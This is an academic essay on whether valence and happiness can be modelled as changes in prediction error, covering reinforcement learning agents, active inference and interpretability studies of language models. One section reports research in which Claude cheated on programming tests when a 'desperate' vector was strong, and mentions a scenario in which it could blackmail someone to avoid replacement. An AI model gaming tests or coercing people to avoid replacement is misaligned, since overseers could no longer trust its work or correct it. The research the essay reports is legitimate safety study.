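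"A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents" gives the example of Mary, who gets a free drink on a plane and then hears that the engines have failed. The drink is better than she expected, but her future now looks far worse, so her happiness is negative overall. If she had been sure all along that the plane would crash, the announcement would have changed little and the drink would have made her happy.

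An agent can therefore be happy because it is lucky or because it was too pessimistic. Once its expectations are correct, only luck remains, and good and bad luck cancel out on average. The TD error is r + γV(next) − V(now), and a correct V(now) equals the average of r + γV(next), so the error averages zero. This holds however good the agent's situation is, because a better situation raises V(now) and the average of r + γV(next) by the same amount.

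Daswani and Leike connect this result to the hedonic treadmill, the tendency of people to return to their usual level of happiness after events such as winning a lottery or becoming paralysed. But that usual level differs from person to person, and they admit that their definition doesn't explain why, since it predicts that everyone with correct expectations returns to exactly zero. Their comparison with ratings from the smartphone gambling game was inconclusive, because adding up people's recent rewards predicted the ratings about as well as their definition did.

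The proof also works for any other quantity that measures the difference between an outcome and a correct forecast of it. For example, a weather forecaster with accurate probabilities has an average error of zero in any climate. The result therefore applies to happiness only if we already have reason to define happiness in terms of these errors.

Pessimistic agents give a reason to doubt the definition of happiness as temporal-difference error. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gets a reward of −1 at every step forever, so the true value of its situation is −10. If it never learns and always estimates −20, its error at every step is −1 − 18 + 20 = +1. By the definition it is permanently happy, because each reward is higher than its estimates imply. Daswani and Leike discuss agents like this and object that they wouldn't act sensibly. That is a good reason not to build one, but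 it doesn't explain why we should call it happy.

Daswani and Leike prove that an agent's average happiness can't be above zero if it learns how much it could earn by always choosing the best action but sometimes chooses another. Jacobs had found something similar in his maze, where agents that assumed they would always choose well had more hope but less joy than realistic ones.

The definition works better for brief reactions than for how well a life is going. Broekens points out that a severe lack of food or friends reduces well-being in the long run, and he suggests that mood might correspond to the value of an agent's situation and emotions to changes in that value. The distinction matters in practice because Daswani and Leike hope that a theory of happiness will help set ethical standards for the treatment of algorithms. If the TD error were the only standard, an engineer could end an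 agent's unhappiness by leaving it in the same bad conditions until it expected nothing better.

### Only rewards or only punishments

Suppose two agents get a reward that depends on a coin toss at every step, forever. One gets 1 or 3, and the other gets −3 or −1. Both have a discount factor of 0.9 and know the odds:

| | Only rewards | Only punishments |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the situation | 20 | −20 |
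| Error after the better result | 3 + 18 − 20 = +1 | −1 − 18 + 20 = +1 |
| Error after the worse result | 1 + 18 − 20 = −1 | −3 − 18 + 20 = −1 |

The agents have the same happiness at every toss, although one gets only rewards and the other only punishments. In general, adding a constant d to every reward changes each value by d/(1 − γ), and the two changes cancel in the TD error:

d + γd/(1 − γ) − d/(1 − γ) = 0

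The errors match only after the values have adjusted. If the first agent were suddenly put in the second agent's situation, its average error would be −4 at first and then shrink to zero. The argument also holds only if the task never ends or has a length the agent can't change. In a maze with an exit, a bonus for every step could make it worthwhile for the agent never to leave.

Daswani and Leike regard this as an advantage of their definition. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which actions are best, so they think it shouldn't change how happy the agent is. Moerland and colleagues prefer the TD error to the reward for the same reason. On this view, the zero point of a reward scale is as arbitrary as 0°C, and the second agent's life looks like punishment only because of the numbers the programmer chose.

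That defence works for two agents that toss coins, but not for animals. An animal that has learned to expect constant burns could have the same TD errors as one that has learned to expect constant meals, yet hardly anyone would think their lives equally good. Broekens's theory can account for the difference because it grounds reward in the body, but the difference then lies in the rewards, not the errors. To draw this distinction for an artificial agent, we would need to find something in its design, other than the numbers its programmer chose, that makes some of its rewards bad for it.

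## Error signals in language models

Programmers write the calculation of TD error into an agent in a maze, but not into a language model, which is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). A separate program calculates the model's errors during training, but that doesn't mean the model itself encodes or uses them.

### Five conditions

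Someone who claims that a system has an error signal could mean any of five things:

1. An observer can define the quantity for that system.
2. A training program, or the system's own learning rule, computes it.
3. An internal state of the system encodes it.
4. The system uses that state.
5. The system represents the quantity as how it is itself doing.

A signal meets the third and fourth conditions if it is represented, but not if it is merely computed. The fifth condition is stricter because the signal must track the system's own performance. A football commentator keeps track of how well a team is playing and uses this to choose his words, but he isn't tracking his own performance. A system can also meet a later condition without meeting an earlier one, since it may encode a quantity that no training program computed.

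| System and quantity | Observer can define it | Training program or learning rule computes it | Internal state encodes it | System uses that state | Represents it as how it is doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat: gap between temperature and setting | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thermostat: speed at which the gap closes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| TD learner: TD error | Yes | Yes | Yes, briefly | Yes | No |
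| Joffily and Coricelli's agent: change in free energy | Yes | Yes | Partly, as a change in uncertainty | Yes | No |
| Hesp and colleagues' rat: inferred valence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguably |
| Language model in training: loss | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | No, the training program does | No |
| Language model in use: TD error on a simple task | Yes | No | Approximately | Probably | Not shown |
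| Language model in use: confidence in an answer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Possibly |

Joffily and Coricelli suggest that people may represent their own valence explicitly, but they think valence can exist and guide learning without such a representation, as it does in their agent. So a system doesn't have to meet the fifth condition in their theory.

Hesp and colleagues' simulated rat comes closer to meeting this requirement, because it has a belief about its own valence state. *Consciousness in active inference* likewise treats precision on the action model as a system's evaluation of how well its model fits the world. But the rat's belief is about how it is doing only if we accept the researchers' labeling of the state as valence.

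### Errors in training

Training usually begins with pretraining on a huge amount of text, mostly by people. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training program checks the one that actually comes next:

loss = −ln p(actual next token)

During training, a language model's loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, also called the token's surprise. If the text is "The cat sat on the mat" and the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.61. The training program then works backwards through the network's weights, or connection strengths, to calculate the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The next time the model processes the same words, it might give "mat" a probability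 of 0.25, for a loss of about 1.39.

The training program calculates the loss after the model has made its prediction, and doesn't give the model the result as input. The loss affects the model only by changing its weights. Loss usually falls during training, and the training program records this, but the model's internal activity doesn't have to encode it. It would therefore be careless to conclude from the falling loss alone that pretraining is pleasant throughout under Joffily and Coricelli's definition.

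Further training, called post-training, turns the model into an assistant. It often includes reinforcement learning. In one common version, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program scores them and calculates

advantage = reward − average reward for that question

If 2 of 8 answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct answer has an advantage (its reward minus the average) of +0.75, and each wrong one has −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. Other versions replace the average with a prediction from a second network, which brings the advantage closer to a TD error.

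The advantage compares a result with a standard, so it resembles a reward prediction error. It also falls to zero when all 8 answers are correct. But the program calculates it after the model has finished writing, so it cannot affect those answers.

In ordinary use, a language model's weights stay fixed and no loss or reward is calculated. A user's complaint becomes part of a loss or reward only if a developer later trains the model on it. Any error signal during a conversation must therefore come from the model's processing of its context, the text it has been given and has written so far.

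### Finding a signal and testing whether the model uses it

When a language model predicts a token, it can use its internal states from earlier in the context. It could therefore compare an earlier prediction with what came next, or estimate how well a task is going. Training doesn't directly require it to do either, but both might help it predict text.

Researchers often look for such quantities with a probe, a small model trained to predict the quantity from the language model's internal activity. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that linear probes test whether information is present, not whether the language model uses it.

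To test whether the model uses a state, researchers have to change it. They can switch it off, or they can steer the model:

steered activity = original activity + α × direction

In steering, the direction added to the model's activity might be the average difference in activity between confident and unconfident answers, and α sets how strongly it is applied. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this method to look for a causal link between internal activity and stated confidence in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. If steering changes behaviour in the expected way, the direction probably plays a causal role in that behaviour. But a large α can also disrupt unrelated processing, and even a clean result doesn't show what the internal state represents.

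### TD errors in Llama

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B three small tasks. In the first, Llama chose left or right twice per round, and only the second choice earned a reward. Its weights didn't change, so it could learn only from the earlier rounds in its context. Over 30 rounds it did better than chance, while the 8-billion-parameter version did not. A learner that used TD errors to estimate the value of each action predicted Llama's choices better than one that considered only immediate rewards.

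Demircan and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on each of Llama's 80 blocks of layers. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents the model's activity as a combination of a few features. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD errors of the simulated learner, and it jumped when a reward or the result of a move was unexpected. When the researchers switched it off, Llama earned less and its choices looked less like those of a TD learner.

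A correlation of 0.58 accounts for about a third of the variation, and some of that correlation may be due to chance, because the researchers picked the best match from many features. The intervention makes chance a less likely explanation, but the control was to switch off the feature least correlated with TD errors, and that feature may do little in this task anyway. A stricter control would switch off an equally active feature that tracks something else, such as Llama's last choice.

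In the second task, Llama read records of 50 simulated agents learning to cross a grid and predicted their moves. Four features each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the agents' TD errors, and switching them off made Llama's predictions worse. These correlations were stronger than the one in the first task, but the errors were the agents' rather than Llama's own, and Llama was using the agents' successes and failures to predict their behavior.

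In the third task, which had no rewards, Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 places and predicted the next place. TD learning can also estimate which places tend to follow which in the long run, and one feature had a correlation of 0.60 with the error in that estimate. Switching off the best-matching feature lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Each place had about four neighbours, so even perfect knowledge of the network would give an accuracy of only about 25%. An unexpected place is neither good nor bad in this task, so a feature that behaves like a TD error isn't necessarily a candidate for valence.

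Demircan and colleagues also looked in the language model for the surprise of a learner that only counts how often each place follows another. The best correlation was only 0.18. A language model may therefore encode a fairly elaborate error while barely encoding a simpler one that an observer could calculate from the same text.

The researchers caution that they trained their autoencoders separately for each task and studied one model, so the results don't show that Llama has a general-purpose TD error.

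### Value during reasoning

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for value and TD errors in models solving problems step by step. They define the value of a partial solution as the probability that the model will reach a correct answer from there. Their probes could predict success from less than 1% of the numbers in a layer's internal state. They call these numbers "value neurons" and found them in several models, on mathematics, coding and other tasks.

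They then set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero in a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Test | Normal accuracy | Without value neurons in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC (reasoning) | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions (factual recall) | 27.2% | 24.2% |

When Xu and colleagues removed the value neurons from layer 5, accuracy on MATH500 fell to 1.2%, while removing a random 1% of neurons had almost no effect. This suggests that the value neurons matter for reasoning, but not necessarily because they encode value. A student who lost all sense of how well she was doing might waste time on bad approaches but could still solve some easy problems, so a fall to almost nothing looks more like general damage. Damage also has more chances to cause a mistake in a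 long solution than in a short factual answer. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary and acknowledge that the value neurons may overlap with unusually large numbers in the model's internal state.

The researchers estimated TD errors by dividing each solution into paragraphs and having the model finish it several times from the end of each one. If 2 of 10 attempts succeed when started before a paragraph and 7 of 10 succeed when started after it, the TD error for that paragraph, without discounting, is 0.7 − 0.2 = +0.5. The activity of a small set of "dopamine neurons" predicted these errors. In one example, a neuron's activity peaked when the model found a key step, and in another it dipped when the model made a logical mistake.

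This signal is the closest of those described here to a relative rate of progress on the model's own task. Xu and colleagues also found that removing value neurons from earlier layers stopped the dopamine neurons from predicting TD errors, which suggests that the two kinds of neuron are connected. They used the dopamine neurons to guide a search for better solutions, but there the search program uses the signal, so the search's success isn't evidence that the model uses it.

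### Confidence and progress

The evidence that models use their confidence is stronger. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) studied models that could decline to answer a question. Steering their internal activity changed how often they declined. Changes in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect, and changes in the policy that turns confidence into a decision accounted for another 26%. The share of questions declined ranged from 27% to 82% across models.

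*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found evidence that a model stores an estimate of its confidence before it is asked for a rating and retrieves it later, rather than working it out only when asked. The paper tested this by steering the model at a point in the text before the request, where the request can't yet affect the model's activity. The stored estimate was more than a copy of the probabilities the model had given to the words in its answer.

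Confidence in an answer is about something the model did, so it is a better candidate for the fifth condition than another agent's TD error. But the model may only be estimating how hard the question is for anyone. Researchers could check whether its internal confidence predicts its own mistakes better than it predicts the mistakes of another model with similar overall accuracy. Confidence is also a level, so to have a rate, the model would need to encode how its confidence is changing.

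Studies of task progress leave the same gap. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used probes to estimate how far a model had got through its reasoning, and compared the results with estimates based only on token count. A model could be 90% of the way through its reasoning and heading for a wrong answer, so these estimates don't show whether it is on course for a correct one.

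*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) examined a model that controls a robot using images and written instructions. A probe of the model's middle and deep layers accounted for 33% to 39% of the variation in task progress. The probe's estimate also changed when the instruction named a different target, so it reflected more than elapsed time. An observer could calculate the robot's rate of progress from the difference between successive estimates, but this doesn't show that the model does so itself.

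### Desperation after failed tests

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average over all emotions to get an emotion vector, which is a direction in the model's activity. The main dimension along which the vectors differed had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The researchers don't find this surprising, since human writing already relates emotions in this way.

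The vectors also affected the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and gave each activity a score like a chess rating. The scores ranged from 583 for helping to defraud elderly people to 2,465 for being trusted with something important. Steering towards "blissful" while the model processed an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and steering towards "hostile" lowered it by 303.

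The most relevant case for theories of progress is a programming task that the model couldn't complete without cheating. The "desperate" vector became more active as the model's solutions kept failing the tests, and less active after the model found a trick that passed them without solving the problem. Across seven such tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered away from desperation and about 70% of the time when steered towards it.

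This pattern resembles negative affect after slow progress, but it doesn't show whether the vector follows the level of error, the rate of progress or that rate relative to expectation. The model's writing also became more frustrated as the failures continued, so the vector may have followed the words rather than the failures. An experiment could borrow the design that Lawrence, Carver and Scheier used with people. One model would receive reports of 8, 6 and then 4 failed tests, and another would receive reports of 0, 2 and then 4. Both would end with 4 failures, so a difference in the vector would suggest that the trend matters.

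Pleasantness alone also doesn't explain how the vectors affect behaviour. In a scenario where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common.

The emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion helps to predict the next few words, and the model uses the same vectors for itself, users and fictional characters. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for an emotional state that persists throughout a conversation but found no convincing evidence of one. The model could still retrieve emotional information from earlier in the conversation, so an emotion could have a lasting influence without being constantly active.

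Emotional words in a model's output are weaker evidence than these experiments. People often write "I'm desperate", so a model can produce the phrase by predicting what a person would write. Post-training also changes how a model describes itself. When asked about being retired, Claude said before post-training that it had no strong fear of being shut down, and afterwards that there was something unsettling about obsolescence. The emotion vectors changed too, so the difference was not only in wording. Calm words aren't reliable evidence either, because steering towards desperation could make the model cheat without any visible emotion in its text.

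### Is a represented signal enough?

If researchers found a state in a language model that tracked whether its task was going better or worse than expected, and that made the model continue or change course, there would be a good case for calling it functional valence. The state would do much of what we expect a feeling to do. The model wouldn't need a concept of itself, just as we wouldn't require one of a rat before saying it had such a signal about food.

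Sofroniew and colleagues reject the objection that a model's emotions belong only to a character it is playing, because the model does its work by playing that character. A novelist can imagine a desperate thief without stealing anything, but a language model submits different code when it represents its assistant character as desperate.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that this kind of influence isn't enough to show that a model has emotions. A model trained on human writing will learn how fear, anger and joy relate to each other and use these concepts to predict text, so steering them should change what it writes even if it has no emotions of its own. The paper requires evidence of a structure that tracks the system's own history and circumstances and that human emotion concepts can't fully explain.

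Some observations suggest that a language model's internal representations can track its own situation. During a long programming session, Claude's "desperate" vector became more active when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. But a story about a programmer running out of time might activate the same vector for the same reason.

Researchers could show a model the same series of failed tests twice, once as its own work and once as a colleague's log to summarise. If the signal changed the model's strategy only when the failures were its own, that would be evidence that the model distinguishes its own progress from someone else's. If the signal had the same effects in both cases, it would be better described as knowledge about failure. Even a positive result wouldn't meet Balduzzi's requirement that valence belong to a self-sustaining system, and it wouldn't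 show whether the model feels anything.

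## Whether the models explain feeling or redescribe it

A model could predict exactly when people feel good without explaining why they feel anything at all. It could also do little more than restate familiar facts, if "her error fell faster than expected" just means that things went well for her. How serious these worries are depends on what the model is meant to explain.

### What the models claim

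| Claim about the quantity | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It goes up and down with feeling | Rutledge and colleagues' happiness equation | Ratings that don't follow it |
| Changing it changes feeling | Lawrence and colleagues' feedback experiment | Changing it and finding no effect on feeling |
| It does the job that valence does | Joffily and Coricelli's agent, which learns faster when free energy rises | Evidence that valence doesn't do this job in people |
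| It is valence | Van de Cruys's theory | One clear case of valence without it |

Evidence for a weaker claim about valence and error is easily mistaken for evidence for a stronger one. A steady toothache hurts even when error isn't changing, which is a serious problem for the claim that valence is the rate at which error falls. Falling error could still be one of several causes of pleasure. Carver and Scheier make one claim about what affect is and another about what it does, and the second could be false even if the first is true.

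Daswani and Leike define happiness as the temporal-difference error. Experiments can't refute a definition, but we can ask whether this one describes anything we care about. Most researchers who study curiosity make no claim about pleasure.

### Who decides what is good?

Hesp and colleagues give the simulated rat preferences before it enters the maze, with log-odds of +4 for food and −6 for a shock. If the only other outcome is a neutral one with log-odds of 0, the rat treats food as about 55 times as probable as the neutral outcome, and a shock as about 400 times less probable. An arm with a 90% chance of food and a 10% chance of a shock then has an expected utility of about −1, and an arm with those chances reversed has about −9.

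If we swapped the rat's preferences for food and shocks, we would also swap their utilities. The rat would look for shocks, become more confident when its search went well, and infer that its valence was positive. No other part of the model would have to change. The model therefore explains how an agent that already prefers food should adjust its confidence, but not why food is good and shocks are bad.

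Modellers can leave preferences out, but the resulting signal doesn't distinguish good from bad. For example, Shah and Pashea's agent becomes more confident when a partner cheats it, if it expected the cheating.

The natural reply is that animals get their preferences from evolution, because animals that enjoyed being burned would have left few descendants. Biologists can measure the temperatures an animal needs, so its preferences aren't arbitrary in the way the rat's +4 is.

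The idea that valence is departure from an evolved preference explains well why animals avoid burns, but it doesn't yet explain why burns feel bad. Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, points out that the body regulates blood pressure without any feeling. Evolution presumably shaped the target for blood pressure too, so departing from an evolved preference can't be enough for valence.

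Balduzzi tries to replace the list of preferences with a single reference point, the state in which a system can no longer respond to anything. He argues that moving towards this state is worse for the system because reaching it ends the system and the system drifts there unless it acts. But he still had to choose what his simulated body would learn, and this choice determined whether an injury felt bad or good at first.

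Natural selection would eliminate animals that enjoyed being injured, so Balduzzi can explain why surviving animals have pain signals that reduce their responsiveness. But he assumes that the reduction feels bad. He writes that "Jacobians are neither for nor against anything" and presents the assumption as a hypothesis.

### Fitting any feeling

Even if nature fixes the preferences, a modeller still has to choose a generative model, the level of it that matters, a period of time and an expected rate. Suppose a student's prediction error about her thesis was 10 yesterday afternoon, 7 this morning and 4 an hour ago, and is 5 now:

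| The modeller's choice | Valence now |
|---|---|
| Change over the last hour | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| Change since this morning | 7 − 5 = +2 |
| Change since yesterday, with an expected fall of 3 | 5 − 3 = +2 |
| Change since yesterday, with an expected fall of 8 | 5 − 8 = −3 |

Whether the student says she feels good or bad, two of the four rows fit.

Modellers define and calculate valence in different ways. *Geometric Hyperscanning of Affect under Active Inference* lists earlier work that treated valence as the rate of change of free energy, as a judgement about one's own thinking, as an inference about the body, and as a shift between ways of processing information. Its own version has a setting for how strongly each agent reacts to surprises. Schumann and colleagues adapted Pattisapu and colleagues' formula to driving. They divided it by the length of the simulation's time step, so that valence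 wouldn't depend on that length, and smoothed out random fluctuations. These are sensible engineering decisions, but they don't tell us what time period the brain uses.

*Losing Ourselves* applies one framework to two opposite reactions to losing the sense of self. People with depersonalisation can find the loss devastating, while some meditators associate a similar loss with lasting peace and joy. The paper attributes the distress to a person's inference that she has lost control over whether her needs are met. Meditators, by contrast, seem to gain control over which desires and sensations they take seriously.

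Loss of control may well explain why some meditators are frightened when they lose their sense of self. But if we infer the loss of control from their distress, we have explained nothing. Researchers could test the explanation by measuring people's sense of control when they start learning to meditate, then using it to predict who will later be frightened.

Flexibility also has a statistical cost. Suppose one theory can accommodate good, bad and neutral feelings equally well, so it gives each a probability of 1/3. A stricter theory gives 80% to one of them and 10% to each of the others. If the stricter theory is right about 8 people out of 10, the results are

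(0.8⁸ × 0.1²) / (1/3)¹⁰ ≈ 99

times as probable under the stricter theory. The flexible theory never made a mistake, but it also never risked one.

To test a theory of valence fairly, researchers would have to fix the following before looking at anyone's ratings:

- the generative model and its preferences, estimated from choices or bodily measurements
- which levels of the model count, and how much
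- the period over which they measure change
- the expected rate and how it adapts
- how the resulting number translates into a rating.

Researchers could estimate a model's parameters in one session and use them to predict how the same people will feel in another. Some of the estimates may have to come from ratings, but those ratings should come only from the first session.

The gambling experiments come closest to this, because the experimenter sets the odds and the prizes, although researchers still fit the weights to the ratings. Balduzzi also makes some risky predictions. For example, reassurance should end dread without any change in the body's energy reserve. If someone needs food, however, reassurance should relieve her hunger only until her body corrects the false signal. He says such claims fail if the predicted difference is absent or reversed.

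### Different equations with the same predictions

Two theories can also be hard to separate because their equations give the same numbers. Affective charge depends on G, which combines what a plan is expected to achieve with what the agent expects to learn from it. When ambiguity is negligible, so that no plan would teach the rat more than another, only the differences in expected utility matter. The formula then becomes

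affective charge = average utility of the plans after the news − average utility before

where each plan's utility is weighted by its probability. In the earlier example, the rat gave going left a probability of 88% and then saw evidence for it. If the two plans have utilities of −1 and −3 and nothing to teach, their average utility rises from −1.24 to −1.01. The difference is +0.23, which is the affective charge we calculated before. It is also a reward prediction error, because the rat's prospects turned out 0.23 better than it expected.

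If happiness follows this number, we can't tell from the ratings whether the brain is tracking reward or confidence in its plans. The language of active inference would then add nothing to the prediction.

An experiment could separate the two by varying what people can learn while keeping their average earnings the same. Suppose a computer game has two roads that pay the same on average. One road passes a lookout with a view of an area participants will never visit, so the view can't help them earn more. Participants know that each road is equally likely to be open, and then get a message about which one is open that is correct about 95% of the time.

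If the view is worth 0.5 units of information gain, a message that the lookout road is open gives an affective charge of about +0.17, and a message that the other road is open gives about −0.27. The reward prediction error is zero in both cases. The messages are equally surprising, so a theory based on surprise alone would predict the same feeling after both.

In another part of the experiment, participants would have only one road and so nothing to decide, and some would find an unexpected £5 on it. Those who did would have a positive reward prediction error but, like the football fan with only one plan, no affective charge. If people enjoyed both the lookout message and the £5, neither formula alone would explain their reactions.

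A defender of reward prediction error could say that a nice view is a reward. The researchers should therefore find out beforehand how much money each participant would give up for it. If they then counted that amount as reward, the two theories might make the same prediction about the lookout and disagree there only about words. The theories would still make different predictions about the £5, provided the researchers had also asked beforehand about any other plans it might affect.

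Balduzzi's theory instead predicts that the same forecast error feels worse when the body's reserves are low. If experimenters told hungry and well-fed volunteers that lunch would be an hour late, the hungry ones should mind more. That result would count against a theory in which feeling depends only on the size of the error. It wouldn't count against reward prediction error, because food is worth more to hungry people, so the same delay is a greater loss to them.

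### Why would a function feel like anything?

The philosopher David Chalmers argues that we could explain everything a brain does and still not know why conscious experience accompanies it. A full account of how the brain tells red from green, for example, wouldn't explain why red looks the way it does. If he is right, learning exactly how the brain calculates progress wouldn't tell us why progress is pleasant.

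Solms, who developed his view with Karl Friston, agrees that vision and memory can work without awareness, but argues that Chalmers chose the wrong functions and that feeling is the one we need to explain. Reflexes are enough in predictable situations, but an animal in an unfamiliar one has to judge how well its needs are being met. Solms proposes that the animal feels growing uncertainty about a need as unpleasant and shrinking uncertainty as pleasant, and that consciousness is "felt uncertainty".

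*Bayesian theories of consciousness*, a review, reconstructs his argument with an analogy. Lightning and thunder are two appearances of one electrical discharge, and neither causes the other. In the same way, experience and brain activity would be two appearances of one underlying process, so it would be a mistake to ask how the brain produces experience.

Solms also points to children born without a cerebral cortex who smile, laugh and cry at appropriate moments, and to patients who fall into a coma after damage to a small part of the brainstem. If the children's reactions express feelings, this is good evidence that feeling doesn't require a cortex, but much weaker evidence that their pleasure consists of falling uncertainty.

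He concedes that an unconscious mechanism could conceivably do the same job, but replies that this doesn't show how our brains do it. Many animals use legs, after all, even though it's possible to move without them. However, once we know how legs push against the ground, we understand why an animal with legs moves, while knowing how a brain tracks uncertainty doesn't make it similarly clear why the tracking is felt.

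Solms also asks who has ever heard of a feeling that nobody can feel. There can't be one if "feeling" means something felt, but he would still have to show that the brain's tracking of uncertainty is a feeling and not a signal that guides behaviour unconsciously.

In *Consciousness in active inference*, the philosopher George Deane argues that experience depends on a system's estimate of how reliable its own action model is. He considers the objection that active inference reveals only what accompanies the contents of experience and doesn't explain why there is a subject who has them. He replies that such a system evaluates everything it senses by what it means for its own ability to act. The information therefore matters to the system, and its evaluation is subjective in the sense that it can be overconfident or underconfident.

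The simulated rat also estimates how far to trust its plans and can get this wrong. Deane can deny that the rat has experiences, because his theory says experience requires estimates at many levels, from moving a finger to coping with life in general, that help keep an organism alive. But then he needs to explain why adding levels turns an unfelt estimate into a felt one. His theory is better at explaining why experience would be concerned with what we can do than at explaining why there is experience at all.

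### Value, the self and model fit

Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Valence Computation as Higher-order Inference via Conceptual Self-Processing*, object that formulas based on prediction error risk confusing emotion with a general state of surprise. They think valence is a judgement about what a situation means for oneself, and propose

valence = α × PE × SR + β × V

PE is the mismatch between how a person sees herself in the situation and how she expected to see herself. SR is the most relevant version of herself, and V is the valence of the past episode the situation most reminds her of. The weights α and β determine how much each part counts. A student who fails an exam might feel ashamed because she thought of herself as clever, and feel worse because she remembers an earlier failure.

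The formula explains valence partly by earlier valence, which leaves open why the earlier failure felt bad. Jiang and Luo's model also gives each stimulus an intrinsic value that depends on the state of the body, which could stop the regress. But then the good and bad come from the body, as in the other theories. The mismatch also has no sign, since Jiang and Luo describe it as a distance, so something else has to determine whether a person who surprises herself feels pride or shame.

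Jiang and Luo disagree with Solms about the children without a cortex. They regard reactions produced below the cortex as unconscious, and think that felt valence depends on a network that includes part of the prefrontal cortex. The children's smiles can't settle this, because both sides expect them. Solms's better evidence is that patients whose prefrontal lobes had been destroyed still said they had feelings. This is a problem for the claim that all felt valence needs this network, though it doesn't rule out Jiang and Luo's account of complicated emotions such as shame.

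The philosopher Peter Carruthers defends a simpler view, that valence represents value. A pleasant feeling presents something as good, and an unpleasant one presents it as bad. On this view, the brain could use falling error as evidence of value, along with the state of the body, memories and forecasts. This fits the gambling experiments, in which happiness depended on guaranteed rewards and expected values as well as on prediction errors. It also allows a toothache to keep feeling bad, because the brain can keep representing the same damage as bad.

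Accepting this view means no longer trying to reduce valence to a single rate. Its proponents must also explain what value is and why representing it feels like anything, since a price tag represents value without feeling anything.

Lindquist (2026), in *Emotions Are Folk Concepts in a Predicting Brain*, suggests that valence may be a by-product of prediction, positive when the brain's model fits its surroundings and negative when it fits poorly. In contrast, she thinks people learn categories such as anger from their culture. In many Western societies, people associate anger with blocked goals and asserting themselves, whereas in Japan they associate it with a breach of harmony and a wish to restore it.

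Lindquist also thinks that valence and arousal may summarise how the body is doing in its surroundings, and that unexpected changes in this summary can alter later predictions. Valence would then have effects even if the brain didn't evolve to produce it, whereas we might expect to be able to remove a mere by-product without affecting how the brain works.

How well a person's model fits her experience can't fully explain how good or bad she feels, because a prisoner may be able to predict every hour of a miserable day. If we reply that her model doesn't fit because she expects to be free, we are again relying on expectations that contain her preferences.

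### What an intervention would have to show

To show that falling error explains pleasure, researchers would have to change how fast the error falls and see what happens to the pleasure. A correlation between the two wouldn't be enough, since a barometer often falls before a storm without causing it.

Showing that the models explain feeling rather than redescribe it would require two results. First, people should feel better when error falls faster, even if their rewards, their bodily state and the final level of error stay the same. Second, if researchers stop error from falling, people should no longer enjoy things they normally enjoy. Without the second result, falling error might be only one of several causes of pleasure.

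Lawrence and colleagues' feedback experiment comes close to the first result for perceived progress, but they didn't test whether people can feel better without perceiving progress.

When Balduzzi blocked the signal that tracked his simulated body's energy reserve, the body ran low on energy without negative valence. When he activated the signal artificially, the body had the negative valence of hunger even with a full reserve. He points out that, similarly, some people don't notice when their blood sugar is dangerously low, and that hormones that signal an empty stomach can make well-fed people hungry.

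These cases suggest that hunger depends more directly on the body's signals than on its needs. They don't show whether a signal's level or its rate of change matters. Researchers could test this by raising the hormone with a drip, holding it steady for several hours, and regularly asking volunteers how unpleasant their hunger is. The unpleasantness should fade once the hormone stops rising if only the rate matters, but last if the level matters. Researchers would also have to check that the brain's response to the hormone stayed steady.

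Lindquist cites an experiment in which people who had taken propranolol, a drug that blocks some of the body's stress response, felt less negative after giving a stressful speech. This is evidence that bodily arousal contributes to the bad feeling, but not that poor model fit does. To test model fit, researchers could leave the arousal alone and tell some of the speakers exactly when and how much their hearts would race. If those speakers felt better than the others even though their hearts raced just as much, model fit would be a more plausible explanation. The researchers would also need to check that the warning hadn't made the speech seem less threatening.

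Enough results like these would justify saying that a model explains why people feel better at one moment than at another, since it would identify the signal responsible and predict the effect of changing it. The claim that valence is that signal would need more evidence, because the two would have to correspond in every case, including steady pain and drug-induced pleasure.

Chalmers could accept all of this and still ask why the signal is felt. Solms could reply that once we have found the function of feeling, there is nothing further to explain. Experiments on people can't easily decide between them, because both would expect people to give the same ratings. Researchers can change an artificial agent's signals much more precisely than a person's, but without a trustworthy report of how the agent feels, they can show only what the signals do.
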